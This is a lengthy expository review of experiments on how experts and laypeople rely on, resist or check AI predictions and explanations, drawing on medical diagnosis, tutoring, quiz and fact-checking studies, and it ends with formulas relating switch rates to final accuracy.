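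The researchers also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, so difficulty didn't differ between the two groups. Participants counted as "deferential" if they were right only when the AI was right. The share of deferential participants was about 7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students, and also about 7 points lower among people who knew more about skin disease. The estimates don't show deference falling steadily with years of experience. Physicians with 10 to 20 years were clearly less deferential than those with one to three, but those with more than 20 were not. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* nevertheless says that resilience "scaled directly with real-world clinical experience".

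This measure can also count lack of skill as deference. If a physician is right 11.5% of the time and the AI is wrong about two of her cases, she has a 78% chance of getting both wrong on her own ($0.885^2$). She would then count as deferential even if she had ignored the AI. More knowledgeable participants will look less deferential partly because they know more answers. The same problem affects the finding that deferential people were less accurate before they saw the AI's advice.

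The measure may be more informative when used to compare groups of similar skill. Some participants saw the AI's prediction before giving any answer. Among physicians who read text, this order raised the share of deferential participants by 19 percentage points. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis first, although final accuracy was about the same in either order.

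### Clinicians who followed wrong advice

An experiment with clinicians who were more accurate to begin with gave a different result. Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, asked 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. Each case had a chest X-ray and a written history. The clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI.

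Some of the AI predictions came from deliberately biased models, including one that tended to predict pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. Half of the clinicians also saw heat maps, which for the biased models could highlight parts of the X-ray irrelevant to the diagnosis, much as the explanation in the husky example highlighted snow. Clinicians have years of training, and one who knows what pneumonia looks like should be able to see that a model has gone wrong if its heat map highlights bone.

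The heat maps did not clearly protect clinicians from biased predictions, which lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them. The difference of 2.3 points (after rounding) could easily be chance, but its 95% interval runs from -2.7 to 7.2, so the heat maps might have helped somewhat. With an ordinary model, clinicians' accuracy rose by 2.9 points with predictions alone and by 4.4 with heat maps as well.

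In an earlier experiment, *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube and colleagues showed chest X-rays with diagnostic advice to 138 radiologists and to 127 physicians from internal and emergency medicine, who read such images less often. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Radiologists rated the advice lower when it was labelled as AI advice, while the other physicians did not. Wrong advice made participants' diagnoses significantly worse whatever its label, so the radiologists' scepticism about AI did not reliably protect their decisions.

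These results conflict with the skin study less than they seem to. They suggest that a competent clinician can lose accuracy by following a wrong prediction, and the physicians in the skin study started with too little accuracy for the same loss to appear. The tasks also differ, since Jabbour's biased models predicted common conditions that fitted the patient's symptoms, while a wrong name for a rash may be easier to rule out.

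### Right advice that experts turned down

Experts also reject advice that would have helped them. Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave professional radiologists an AI's probability estimates for chest X-rays, without explanations, and varied whether the radiologists also saw the patient's clinical history. The history improved their diagnoses, but on average the AI's predictions did not.

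*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reanalyses data from this project and attributes the result to two errors. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and they overlooked how much the AI's evidence overlapped with their own. Because of this overlap, agreement with the AI is weaker confirmation than it seems. The paper also reports a separate experiment in which participants put weight on their own first assessments even though the AI was often more accurate.

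Tutors behaved similarly. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 online workers whether a tutor had praised a student well. Praise counted as good if it recognised what the student did, especially their effort, and didn't just say "good job". Each participant judged 20 responses without AI and 20 in each of four AI conditions, using a one-step procedure. The AI, a version of GPT-4, judged 80% of the responses correctly.

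Without AI, the tutors were right 69.6% of the time and the online workers 71.4%, so the tutors' training gave them no advantage on this task. The tutors still followed the AI less than the online workers did.

| What participants saw | Tutors wrong, AI right | Others wrong, AI right | Tutors wrong, AI wrong | Others wrong, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25.1% | 22.3% | 51.6% | 53.6% |
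| Prediction only | 20.6% | 13.4% | 66.0% | 75.5% |
| Highlighted phrases | 20.2% | 9.9% | 65.4% | 79.2% |
| Written reasons | 15.6% | 11.5% | 75.0% | 79.7% |
| Both | 16.0% | 8.3% | 71.8% | 83.9% |

The two right-hand columns show what the researchers call overreliance, but the top row shows that people got about half of these items wrong even without AI. Seeing only the AI's prediction raised the error rate on these items by 14 percentage points for the tutors and 22 points for the other group.

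Averaged across all conditions, the tutors were less accurate than the untrained participants (71.2% compared with 74.7%). Their reluctance to change their minds helped them reject some wrong predictions, but it also led them to reject a larger number of right ones, because right predictions were four times as common in this experiment.

Written reasons made both groups follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong, but did not significantly change overall accuracy. The effect appears to have been larger for the tutors. Compared with the prediction alone, written reasons raised the tutors' errors by 9 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered them by 5 when it was right. The corresponding changes for the other group were about 4 and 2. The researchers did not test this difference between the groups, and each percentage for a wrong AI is based on only four items per person. Still,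 the result counts against the idea that professional training keeps people from being swayed by a well-written reason.

Explanations have helped experts in some studies. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, a 2023 follow-up by Gaube and colleagues, physicians received only correct advice, with or without marks on the X-ray showing where to look. Accuracy was highest when the advice included marks and was said to come from an AI, and physicians who were not specialists in the task benefited most. Because the advice was always correct, the study shows that marks can overcome resistance to good advice but does not test whether they help physicians recognise bad advice.

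The best evidence of a benefit for specialists comes from *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025). 76 dermatologists diagnosed skin lesions both with an AI's predictions alone and with explanations added. Their balanced accuracy, which gives melanomas and harmless moles equal weight, was 79.9% with predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations. With explanations, 34 dermatologists scored higher, 20 scored lower and 22 scored the same. The gain is small, and some of it could be due to practice if the phase with explanations came later.

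*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, a predecessor from 2024, found that such explanations raised dermatologists' trust and confidence. The system was built to give reasons in dermatologists' own terms, and its reasons closely matched theirs. This may explain why specialists could use the explanations, but it also means that they were plausible to specialists from the start.

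### Following part of a recommendation

Most of these experiments ask for a single answer, whereas treatment often involves several decisions. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), Sivaraman and colleagues showed 24 intensive care clinicians an AI's recommendations for treating real patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors often disagree about how much fluid to give these patients and how much medication to use to raise their blood pressure.

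Explanations generally increased the clinicians' confidence in the AI. Some clinicians ignored its recommendations and some trusted them, but many followed one part of a recommendation and rejected or postponed another, which the researchers call negotiation. For example, a clinician might accept the suggested drug but hold back the fluid for an hour to see how the patient responds. A study that recorded only whether clinicians followed the AI would misleadingly count this as either resistance or reliance.

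*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran et al., 2024) also studied sepsis, with 19 intensive care physicians in a hospital's simulation suite. Each physician assessed six simulated patients, examining a mannequin and the available data while an experimenter played the nurse, and prescribed fluid and blood pressure drugs for the next hour. The physician then saw the AI's recommendation with four kinds of explanation and could revise the prescription. Some recommendations were deliberately unsafe.

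The physicians looked longer at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, so they apparently noticed that something was wrong. But they did not look appreciably longer at any of the explanations when the recommendation was unsafe, and they did not give more attention to the explanations they called useful. A likely reason is that they had just decided on a dose themselves and could see that the AI's was far from it. Their expertise seems to have helped them check the recommendation with little need for its explanation.

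### Knowing the task and knowing the AI

Knowledge of either medicine or AI could help someone notice a classifier's wrong prediction. An experienced dermatologist who has never used a classifier may still see that a lesion is harmless. A programmer who works with classifiers every day but knows nothing about moles may know that classifiers can pick up irrelevant details of a photograph, such as a ruler next to the lesion, and become suspicious if the heat map highlights one.

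Most of the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study knew what pneumonia looks like but not how classifiers go wrong. About two-thirds did not know that AI models could be systematically biased. Someone who has never heard of a model using a patient's apparent age as a shortcut may see a heat map over the bones and assume that the AI has found something subtle there. A reader needs both kinds of knowledge to recognize the map as a warning.

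Experience with AI can also have a different effect from knowledge of the task. In the student drop-out experiment, where nobody was an expert, people with some AI experience were harder to sway with text than people with none, but they were not harder to sway with bar charts. Chen and colleagues' tutoring study can't separate the two effects, because it compared participants only by training. The tutors were also much younger than the online workers (average age 22 versus 39).

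Xu and colleagues included a questionnaire on "human-AI collaboration experience", and laypeople who scored higher on it were slightly more accurate. But the questionnaire covers whether people trust AI, find it reliable or are suspicious of it, so it measures attitude rather than experience. The AI was right 83% of the time, so it is unsurprising that people who trust AI more did better.

A more natural test follows the same experts as they get used to an AI, since their knowledge of the task changes little in that time. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) did this with radiologists who used AI in their ordinary work to detect pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung. Disagreement with the AI fell sharply at first and then levelled off. The researchers say this could reflect either learning or automation bias, a tendency to accept a machine's output without enough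 scrutiny. One could check whether the radiologists had mostly been wrong in the kinds of cases where they stopped disagreeing, which would indicate learning, or mostly right, which would indicate automation bias.

People may simply be learning from experience how accurate the AI is. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* finds that people give an AI's advice more weight when they believe it is more accurate. An expert who underestimates a good system could therefore become more willing to follow it after seeing its record, without reading any explanations.

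### Why experts resist

One possible reason is that experts have information the AI lacks, as in Meehl's broken-leg example. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment made better diagnoses when they had the patient's history, which the AI's predictions did not take into account. Giving those predictions less than full weight is reasonable in such a case, but the radiologists discounted them more than their extra information justified.

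The pulmonary embolism study offers some support from practice. When the AI found no clot and a radiologist diagnosed one anyway, later scans tended to confirm the diagnosis. They confirmed the radiologist's judgment less often when the AI reported a clot and the radiologist rejected it. The radiologists may therefore have had better reasons for some overrides than for others. Later scans are an imperfect check, since whoever reads them may have seen the earlier diagnosis.

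Everyone in the tutoring study read the same text, so private information cannot explain the resistance. The tutors' training might still have helped them see more in the text, but then they should have done better without AI than the online workers did, and they did not. If a tutor is right about 70% of the time, the AI is right about 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, the AI would be right in 63% of their disagreements. Overconfidence is the more likely explanation, although Chen and colleagues did not measure confidence. Some of the tutors' apparent mistakes may also be fair differences of opinion, since the two senior tutors who provided the correct answers did not always agree, and a researcher settled their disagreements.

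It is less clear which of these two explanations fits the physicians in the skin study. They saw only the photographs the AI saw, but they could also draw on their knowledge of skin disease. Xu and colleagues found that the AI did better when the signs of a disease were subtle, while people did better with atypical symptoms or unexpected features in the image. A physician who resisted the AI mainly in atypical cases would have been using her knowledge well. But physicians who were right 11.5% of the time on their own had good reason to rely on an AI that was right 79% of the time, and they seem to have done so less than they should have.

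Fear of liability is another possible reason doctors resist AI advice. A doctor may expect more blame for a mistake made by following a machine than for one made by using her own judgment. This fear is unlikely to explain much of the resistance in experiments, where a wrong answer has no consequences, unless doctors bring defensive habits from work. It can also encourage a doctor to follow the AI, since she has to answer for wrongly overruling it.

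In the embolism study, radiologists accepted the AI's negative results more readily than its positive ones. A radiologist who mainly feared being blamed for a missed clot would do the opposite. However, most scans for a suspected embolism show no clot, so a negative result is more likely to be right, and the pattern may have nothing to do with blame. An experiment could separate liability from overconfidence by telling half of the doctors that they would have to justify to a review board any decision to follow the AI, and the other half any decision to overrule it. If overconfidence is the cause, the two groups should behave much the same.

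### Photographs and patients

A physician who suspects Lyme disease would normally ask about tick bites. She could also touch the rash, find out how long it has been there, ask the patient to come back in a week, or send him to a dermatologist. Physicians in the skin study had to name the disease from a photograph, without even knowing the patient's age. This probably explains some of their low accuracy, and it makes the study a poor guide to how often physicians are right in practice.

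Such experiments withhold much of what an expert would normally know, but give the AI everything it normally uses. They probably understate how often a clinician has a good reason to overrule an AI, and so make resistance look less sensible than it is. But they may also make clinicians look more careful than they are at work. Participants judge a dozen cases in a quiet room, while a doctor at the end of a night shift may accept the AI's answer because she has no time to think about it.

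Half of the moles that laypeople saw in the experiment were melanomas, whereas most moles that worry people are harmless. The AI improved laypeople's accuracy on harmless moles by 11 percentage points and hardly changed it on melanomas. Averages from the experiment therefore can't show how many cancers people would miss or how many needless appointments they would make if they used the same AI at home.

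Nagendran and colleagues' simulation comes closer to a real ward, since the physicians could examine a simulated patient and prescribe a dose. The embolism study took place in clinical practice, but it can't show how radiologists would respond to a deliberately biased AI, because researchers can't assign real patients to dangerous advice. It does show that the radiologists' behaviour changed over time. Experiments with a dozen cases show how clinicians respond to an AI that is new to them, and they may respond quite differently after a year of using it.

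## Using one's own knowledge to check an explanation

Someone who overrules a system needs a way to tell that it has gone wrong, and an explanation can provide one. The best-known example is an experiment with wolves and huskies that LIME's inventors ran in 2016. They trained a classifier on 20 photographs, picked so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. It then labelled 60 other photographs "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. They had built a bad classifier on purpose to find out whether people would notice.

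The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions but no explanations. Eight predictions were right, but the classifier mistook a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations, which showed the parts of the picture that led to each prediction, and answered the same questions.

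Before seeing the explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned the snow or background as something it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow. No comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so a second look may account for some of the change, but it probably doesn't explain why twice as many students mentioned the snow.

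The explanations worked because the students already knew that snow doesn't make an animal a wolf. They also knew from their courses that classifiers pick up accidental patterns, but people can check explanations without that knowledge if someone tells them what to look for. In another experiment in the paper, online workers with no machine learning expertise read explanations from the newsgroup classifier and marked words for deletion if they had nothing to do with the subject. Three rounds of deleting and retraining, each taking under four minutes, made the classifier much more accurate on the web pages.

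In both experiments, people were judging a classifier as a whole. The students could tell a husky from a wolf without help, and they learned from LIME that the classifier would keep making the same mistake. The official has to decide about one student without knowing the answer. Later work has also been less encouraging. Adebayo and colleagues argued in 2022 that such explanations may fail to reveal a false correlation nobody knows about, and the heat maps in Jabbour and colleagues' 2023 experiment did not clearly protect clinicians from biased predictions.

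### What the model does and what is true

*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chacha Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) explains why the reader's own knowledge is essential. LIME and SHAP compute their scores from the classifier and the case, without using the true answer. The official would therefore see the same chart for student 2309 whether he was going to graduate or drop out. The chart can show her how the classifier treats grades and fees, but it contains no information about his future beyond what the classifier used for its prediction.

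The researchers prove this with causal diagrams and illustrate it with an alien who has to sort texts by topic without understanding any human language. An explanation highlights the word "basketball" in a text that a classifier filed under sports. The alien learns that the classifier connects this string of characters with that category, but can't tell whether it should, so the best the alien can do is copy every prediction. Unless people know something about the task, they and the system together can't be more accurate than the system alone.

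Someone who doesn't know the task can still partly check a classifier's predictions if they know its probabilities are reliable. A prediction is more likely to be wrong if the bars on its chart add up to 51% than if they add up to 95%. But when there are only two possible answers, even a 51% prediction is more likely to be right than the other answer. So this person can tell which predictions are doubtful but can't improve any of them.

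Unlike the alien, the official can question whether a feature, such as the round in which a student applied, is relevant at all. She can also question the direction of its effect, for instance if unpaid fees seem to make graduation more likely. Chacha Chen and colleagues call the first an intuition about relevance and the second an intuition about mechanism, and both can be mistaken. In a set of hotel reviews they discuss, the word "Chicago" counts as a sign of a fake because all the fake reviews were about hotels in Chicago, and people who invent a review tend to leave out details such as the street or neighbourhood. A reader who trusted her sense that a city's name is irrelevant would reject good predictions.

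One remedy they suggest is to add the classifier's record to the explanation, for example that it is right 90% of the time when "Chicago" is an important feature. This would help even the alien, because only someone who knows the true answers can calculate that record.

They also ran an experiment with 242 people in the United States, recruited through Prolific. Each participant used age and education to judge whether eight people earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers made up the predictions and the explanations, which named either age or education as more important. For 106 participants, they replaced the names of these facts with "feature A" and "feature B". These participants agreed with 70.64% of the predictions, while those who saw the real names agreed with 54.32%. People who can't judge a prediction tend to accept it, which is also the best policy for the alien.

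Of the participants who saw the real names, 70 believed that education matters more than age and that income rises with both. They agreed with 90.71% of predictions when both the prediction and the explanation fitted these beliefs. When the same predictions came with an explanation that made no sense to them, such as that a person's income was high because they were young, they still agreed with 83.57%. When the prediction went against their beliefs, they agreed with 25% or fewer. Agreement therefore fell by about 7 percentage points when only the explanation made no sense to them, and by more than 65 when they thought the prediction was wrong. These participants were mostly checking the prediction against their own view. Because the predictions were invented, the experiment can't show whether anyone's judgment improved.

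### Thinking aloud about incomes and professions

In 2023, Valerie Chen and colleagues recorded how people apply such knowledge. They chose 26 participants from 237 volunteers, most of them with graduate degrees and plenty of experience with machine learning. Half used census records to judge whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The other half read online biographies and decided whether each person was a psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher or professor.

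After five practice cases with feedback, participants judged 16 cases alone. They then judged the same 16 with a classifier's prediction and an explanation, while thinking aloud. For eight cases, the explanation showed LIME scores as a bar chart or as highlighted words. For the other eight, it showed the two most similar cases from the training data, each with the classifier's prediction and the true answer.

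The recordings suggest that people overrode the classifier in three ways. One was to rely on a strong intuition about the outcome. For example, a participant who knew that some truck drivers earn a lot ignored a prediction that contradicted this. Another was to use intuition about features to find fault with the explanation. One participant noticed that the classifier had picked up the word "university" in a biography but missed "adjunct", and concluded that the person was not mainly a professor. People also looked for signs that a prediction was unreliable, such as mistakes on both of the similar cases. Participants with only a weak view of the answer studied the explanations more closely, but usually followed the classifier if they found nothing wrong or couldn't make sense of them.

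| Task | Alone | With LIME | With similar cases | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% | 62.5% |
| Profession | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% | 62.5% |

With similar cases, people were more accurate than either they or the classifier had been alone. But the researchers had deliberately included many cases that the classifier got wrong, six in every 16. Normally, the income classifier was right 80.8% of the time and the profession classifier 75.4%. If the classifiers had been right that often in the study, and participants had responded to right and wrong predictions as they did, their accuracy with similar cases would have been about 80.7% for incomes and 75.8% for professions, by a calculation from the published counts. Their advantage over the classifier would have almost disappeared, although they would still have done better than with LIME (about 73% on both tasks).

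The next table combines the two tasks and shows how often people's final answers were right, depending on who was right beforehand.

| Before the prediction | Final answer right with LIME | Final answer right with similar cases |
|---|---|---|
| Only the person right | 13 of 31 | 24 of 38 |
| Only the classifier right | 25 of 35 | 26 of 42 |
| Both wrong | 3 of 47 | 10 of 40 |
| Both right | 89 of 95 | 88 of 88 |

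People overrelied on the classifier less with similar cases than with LIME. When the classifier was wrong, they kept 63% of their right answers with similar cases and 42% with LIME. Underreliance increased, but by a smaller amount, as they accepted 62% of the classifier's corrections with similar cases and 71% with LIME. With similar cases they also corrected a quarter of the mistakes they shared with the classifier, which hardly anyone did with LIME.

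Most of this benefit came from predictions where the classifier had also been wrong about both similar cases. This was true of 23 wrong predictions and no right ones, and people reached the right answer in 20 of the 23. They did so in 14 of the other 55 wrong predictions (25%), hardly better than the 21% they managed with LIME. Similar cases therefore helped mainly because they came with true answers. The proof about the alien doesn't apply to similar cases, because no LIME chart contains true answers.

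Other studies fit this account. Valerie Chen and colleagues point out that Wang and Yin found no advantage for examples when they showed only examples the model had got right. In Xu and colleagues' later skin study, showing laypeople similar photographs that all had the predicted diagnosis also did not protect them from wrong predictions.

With only 26 participants, all these comparisons are tentative, and thinking aloud probably made people more attentive than usual. When the prediction was wrong, people did worse with LIME than they had done alone. The prediction may have misled them more than LIME's chart did, but the experiment had no prediction-only condition to test this. Participants were also poor judges of which explanations helped them. Of the 11 who preferred LIME, 7 were more accurate with similar cases.

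### Explanations that let people verify the answer

Signs of unreliability give a reader reason to be careful, but she still has to find the right answer. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation helps people decide only to the extent that it lets them check whether the AI's prediction is correct. Whether the explanation is faithful to the AI's reasoning hardly matters for a single decision. For example, if an AI predicts that a maze has a way out, a route through the maze proves it, even if a different program drew the route.

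Verification can make even a poor system useful. If a person can always tell when the system is right, and solves the other cases alone with her usual accuracy $h$, then their joint accuracy with a system of accuracy $s$ is

$$s + (1-s)\,h$$

Fok and Weld give the example of a system that sorts images into 1,000 categories and is right only 10% of the time. With its help, someone who is right 80% of the time alone would reach 82%, and someone who is right 50% of the time would reach 55%. The official, who is right 65% of the time alone, would reach about 91% with her classifier, which is right 75% of the time. That is 365 of 400 students, the same number she would get right by picking the correct side in every disagreement.

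To check a route highlighted in a maze, the reader needs to know only that walls block the way. A highlighted route reduced overreliance in Vasconcelos and colleagues' large mazes because people could follow it to the exit. However, Fok and Weld note that if the question is whether the maze has a way out, a clear route proves that it has, but a route through a wall doesn't prove that it has none. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, the reader would also have to compare the route with the shortest routes to the other two.

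A factual claim with a source is also easy to check. If a system answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the supporting sentence in an encyclopedia, the reader can confirm the answer in seconds. She has to trust the encyclopedia but not the system. A highlighted sentence of praise in a film review is much weaker evidence that the review is positive, because a complaint may follow, as with the beer reviews.

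An explanation of an income prediction does not let a reader check whether the prediction is right. A chart can show that long hours and a master's degree raised someone's predicted income, but the reader would need a payslip or similar record to know what that person earns. A better chart would not help, because two people with identical records can earn different amounts. The official's task is harder still, because she has to decide before anyone can know whether a student will graduate.

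For tasks like these, an explanation can usually do no more than expose a flaw in the system's reasoning, and Fok and Weld give two reasons why this rarely improves decisions. The reader may miss an error because the reasoning behind it is plausible, or reject a correct answer because the reasoning behind it is bad. Even if she avoids the second mistake, she has to solve the problem from scratch, so she saves no time.

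Fok and Weld support their claim with a table of 29 results from earlier studies. In 21 of them, explanations did not allow verification, and people with AI advice did not outperform both the AI alone and people alone. In five, explanations allowed verification, and people with advice outperformed both. In the other three, people with advice outperformed both with or without explanations. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were public, and it would be easy to classify an explanation as allowing verification because it had worked.

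Their claim is also too strict if it means that only a proof can help. The chart for the student whose grades from abroad arrived late gives the official a good reason to distrust the prediction, even though it can't prove that the student will graduate. The official can make such corrections only when she happens to know the relevant fact. Verification helps more often because it relies on knowledge most people have, such as how to follow a path or read a sentence.

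People can also know from experience when a system fails, without needing an explanation. Fok and Weld mention experienced photographers, who override a camera's automatic exposure in snowy landscapes because they have learned that it goes wrong there. The official could likewise learn that her classifier does badly with exchange students and check those records herself, whatever the charts show.

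### Answering first or waiting

If people have useful knowledge but don't apply it, a designer can try to make them think before they accept a prediction, which researchers call cognitive forcing. For example, people may have to give their own answer first, as in the two-step procedure, or wait for the prediction. According to Valerie Chen and colleagues, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that cognitive forcing helped people rely more appropriately on AI with explanations, but that people liked these designs less because they took more effort.

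Reliance can become more appropriate overall even if underreliance increases somewhat. In Kokje and colleagues' later face-matching experiment, answering first reduced both overreliance and underreliance when people and the AI disagreed, but it didn't correct mistakes they shared. Waiting doesn't tie people to an answer, but the extra time may also make them harder to correct. In the student drop-out experiment, people who took longer over their first answers changed them less often.

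*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) reports on two quiz tournaments with 23 experienced players in nine teams. On each bonus question, a team agreed on an answer before seeing the answers of two AI systems, with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. Choosing one of the two AIs at random would have been right 59.4% of the time.

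The reported error rates were low, at 1.7% for overreliance and 3.9% for underreliance. But in about half of all cases, the team had no answer or little confidence in its answer, and it adopted an AI's answer in 96.3% of those cases. People without a confident answer of their own accept help easily, which lowers the average underreliance rate. When one AI repeated a team's wrong answer, underreliance rose to 64.5%.

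Gor and colleagues attribute this rise to confirmation bias, but it was partly reasonable. When a quiz question has thousands of possible answers, two parties rarely give the same wrong one by chance, so agreement is good evidence. No team in the tournaments saw the AI's answers first, so the results can't show that committing to an answer caused the underreliance. They do suggest that if a designer asks users for a first answer, the risk lies in cases where something else then seems to confirm it.

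### Clues, sources and contradictions

An example from the same tournaments shows how people can use their own knowledge to check an explanation. The question was which element is midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One AI answered carbon, with 93% confidence, and the other nitrogen, with 87%, so a player who went by the confidence scores would have chosen carbon. The first AI had the right method but got the arithmetic wrong. Anyone who knows that boron is number 5 and fluorine number 9 can work out that the answer is number 7, nitrogen.

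Teams abandoned wrong answers at a 12% higher rate when the explanations cited specific clues from the question. The researchers did not assign these explanations at random, so the systems that cited clues may have been better in other ways. One of the researchers watched the recordings and noted why teams revised their answers. Teams cited agreement between the AIs in 54.8% of cases, their own knowledge in 35.0% and an explanation in 4.4%. Revisions based on their own knowledge were right 92.4% of the time, compared with 52.3% for those that followed the confidence scores.

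Players were also poor at judging which explanations to believe. They tended to choose explanations with quotations and wording close to the question. A proper understanding of the question and logical coherence were better signs that the answer was right. Only one of the strongest predictors of players' choices, grounding in evidence, was also among the strongest predictors of a correct answer.

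A link to a source should give readers something better to check. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier question-answering experiment in which people relied less on wrong answers when a language model listed its sources. Yet participants opened a source only 22% to 28% of the time, so they usually can't have checked what it said. The researchers had also picked reliable sources with correct information. In principle, a good source doesn't increase underreliance, because it supports right answers and undermines only wrong ones. Readers don't get this benefit if they only notice that a link exists or if they open an unreliable page.

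Readers can spot contradictions within an explanation without outside knowledge. Participants in Kim and colleagues' study, for example, relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. But a reader who rejects every answer with a contradiction in its explanation will probably reject some right answers too, because a model can give a right answer with muddled reasons.

### Evidence in the same window

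Warren and colleagues asked 208 people on Prolific to assess eight claims with the help of a language model that labelled each one true or false. Participants could open two documents that the model had used with a click in the same window, which made the evidence easier to reach than a link does. One claim was that a windmill could spin until it falls apart without ever producing as much energy as it took to build. The model labelled this false, with a certainty of only 31%. A reader who opened the documents could learn that the claim distorted a quotation, which originally said that a windmill on a good site could repay the energy in three years or less.

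For each claim, participants chose whether to use the model's verdict or do more research. Half of the verdicts were wrong. One group saw only the verdict and a certainty score, another also saw reasons for the verdict, and a third saw reasons for the model's uncertainty.

Participants could tell right verdicts from wrong ones fairly well, using the right ones 73.44% of the time, but they still used the wrong ones 35.70% of the time. Declining to use a right verdict was mild underreliance in this experiment, because it meant doing further research rather than choosing the opposite verdict. A newsroom might accept the extra research to avoid publishing a false claim.

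| What participants saw | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict and certainty only | 72.83% | 35.51% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.09% | 39.49% |
| Reasons for the uncertainty | 71.43% | 32.14% |

The type of explanation made no significant difference. If the small differences are real, reasons for the verdict led people to accept slightly more verdicts, right or wrong, and reasons for the uncertainty led them to accept slightly fewer. Each type would then reduce one kind of error and increase the other.

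The evidence may have had a larger effect, but the experiment can't show how much, because every group had access to it. Almost two-thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim, far more than had followed links in the earlier experiment. Participants also named evidence more often than anything else as a basis for their decisions. Among those who saw no written reasons, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups. A written explanation therefore seems to have replaced some checking, although it did not measurably change which verdicts people used.

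Participants also used the certainty score, following 62.62% of high-certainty verdicts and 46.51% of low-certainty ones. The score did not help them tell right verdicts from wrong ones in this experiment, because the researchers had chosen claims for which high certainty was equally common among both. The documents were the only independent information on screen.

Participants had to judge how reliable the documents were to use them well. The researchers had removed the names of the sources so that opinions of particular publications would not affect the results, and had told everyone to treat the evidence as reasonably reliable. Many participants still said they found the evidence hard to trust without knowing where it came from. Some tried to guess the source from a document's format and language, and most often from whether it contained statistics, which they took as a sign of a respectable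 source.

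## What an explanation adds to a decision

A reader can check an explanation carefully and still decide no better than she would have with the prediction alone. The value of an explanation for a decision is therefore the accuracy people reach with the prediction and the explanation, minus the accuracy they reach in the prediction-only condition:

$$V = A_{\text{prediction and explanation}} - A_{\text{prediction only}}$$

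Comparing people who see explanations with people working alone overstates the explanation's value whenever the prediction itself helps. In the first of three studies by Cohen and colleagues, 27 master's students solved visual puzzles by finding the missing panel in a grid of shapes. They answered alone, then saw an AI's prediction, then saw an explanation, and could change their answer each time. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% after the prediction and 48.8% after the explanation. Accuracy after the explanation was 11.8 percentage points higher than alone, but the prediction had already raised it by 12.8. The explanation's value was therefore about -1 point, which is not significantly different from zero. The explanation did raise the students' confidence, from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale.

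By the third step, participants had already committed themselves twice, which may have left the explanation little room to change anything. Testing each condition on a separate group avoids this problem. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) used two real datasets to compare people who had no AI, people who saw a prediction and people who saw a prediction with an explanation. Seeing the prediction made people more accurate, but adding the explanation had no significant further effect.

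### Switch rates and final accuracy

The drop-out experiment shows how switching affects accuracy. Let $h$ be the accuracy of people's first answers and $s$ the system's accuracy. Let $p$ be the share of disagreements in which people switch when the system is right, and $q$ the share in which they switch when it is wrong. If errors are independent and people keep their answer whenever the system agrees, their final accuracy is

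$$A = h + s(1-h)\,p - h(1-s)\,q$$

Participants' first answers were right 65.5% of the time, and the system was right about 11 of the 15 students (73.3%). If their errors were independent, then in 1,000 decisions both would be right in 480, only the system in 253, only the participant in 175, and neither in 92. When they disagreed, participants switched to the system's answer 48% of the time if it was right, which would correct 121 mistakes, and 34% of the time if it was wrong, which would replace 59 right answers with wrong ones. That would leave 717 right answers, or 71.7%. Spillner and colleagues observed 72.3%, so the assumption of independent errors can't be far off.

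The table applies the same formula to other switch rates from the experiment. It uses 65.5% as the starting value for every group, although the subgroups' actual starting values may have differed.

| Who switched | System right | System wrong | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participants, with and without explanations | 48% | 34% | 71.7% |
| Text readers without AI experience | 76.7% | 73.3% | 72.1% |
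| Text readers with AI experience | 51.1% | 36.9% | 72.0% |
| Bar chart readers with AI experience | 53.0% | 59.0% | 68.6% |
| Someone who always follows the system | 100% | 100% | 73.3% |

The two groups of text readers behaved very differently but reached almost the same accuracy. If people switch equally often whether the system is right or wrong, the formula reduces to $h + p(s-h)$. More switching then raises their accuracy from 65.5% to at most 73.3%, which they could reach without any explanation by copying every prediction. To do better than copying, they have to switch more often when the system is right than when it is wrong, and by a wide enough margin. If they switch 48% of the time when it is right, they have to switch less than about 25% of the time when it is wrong.

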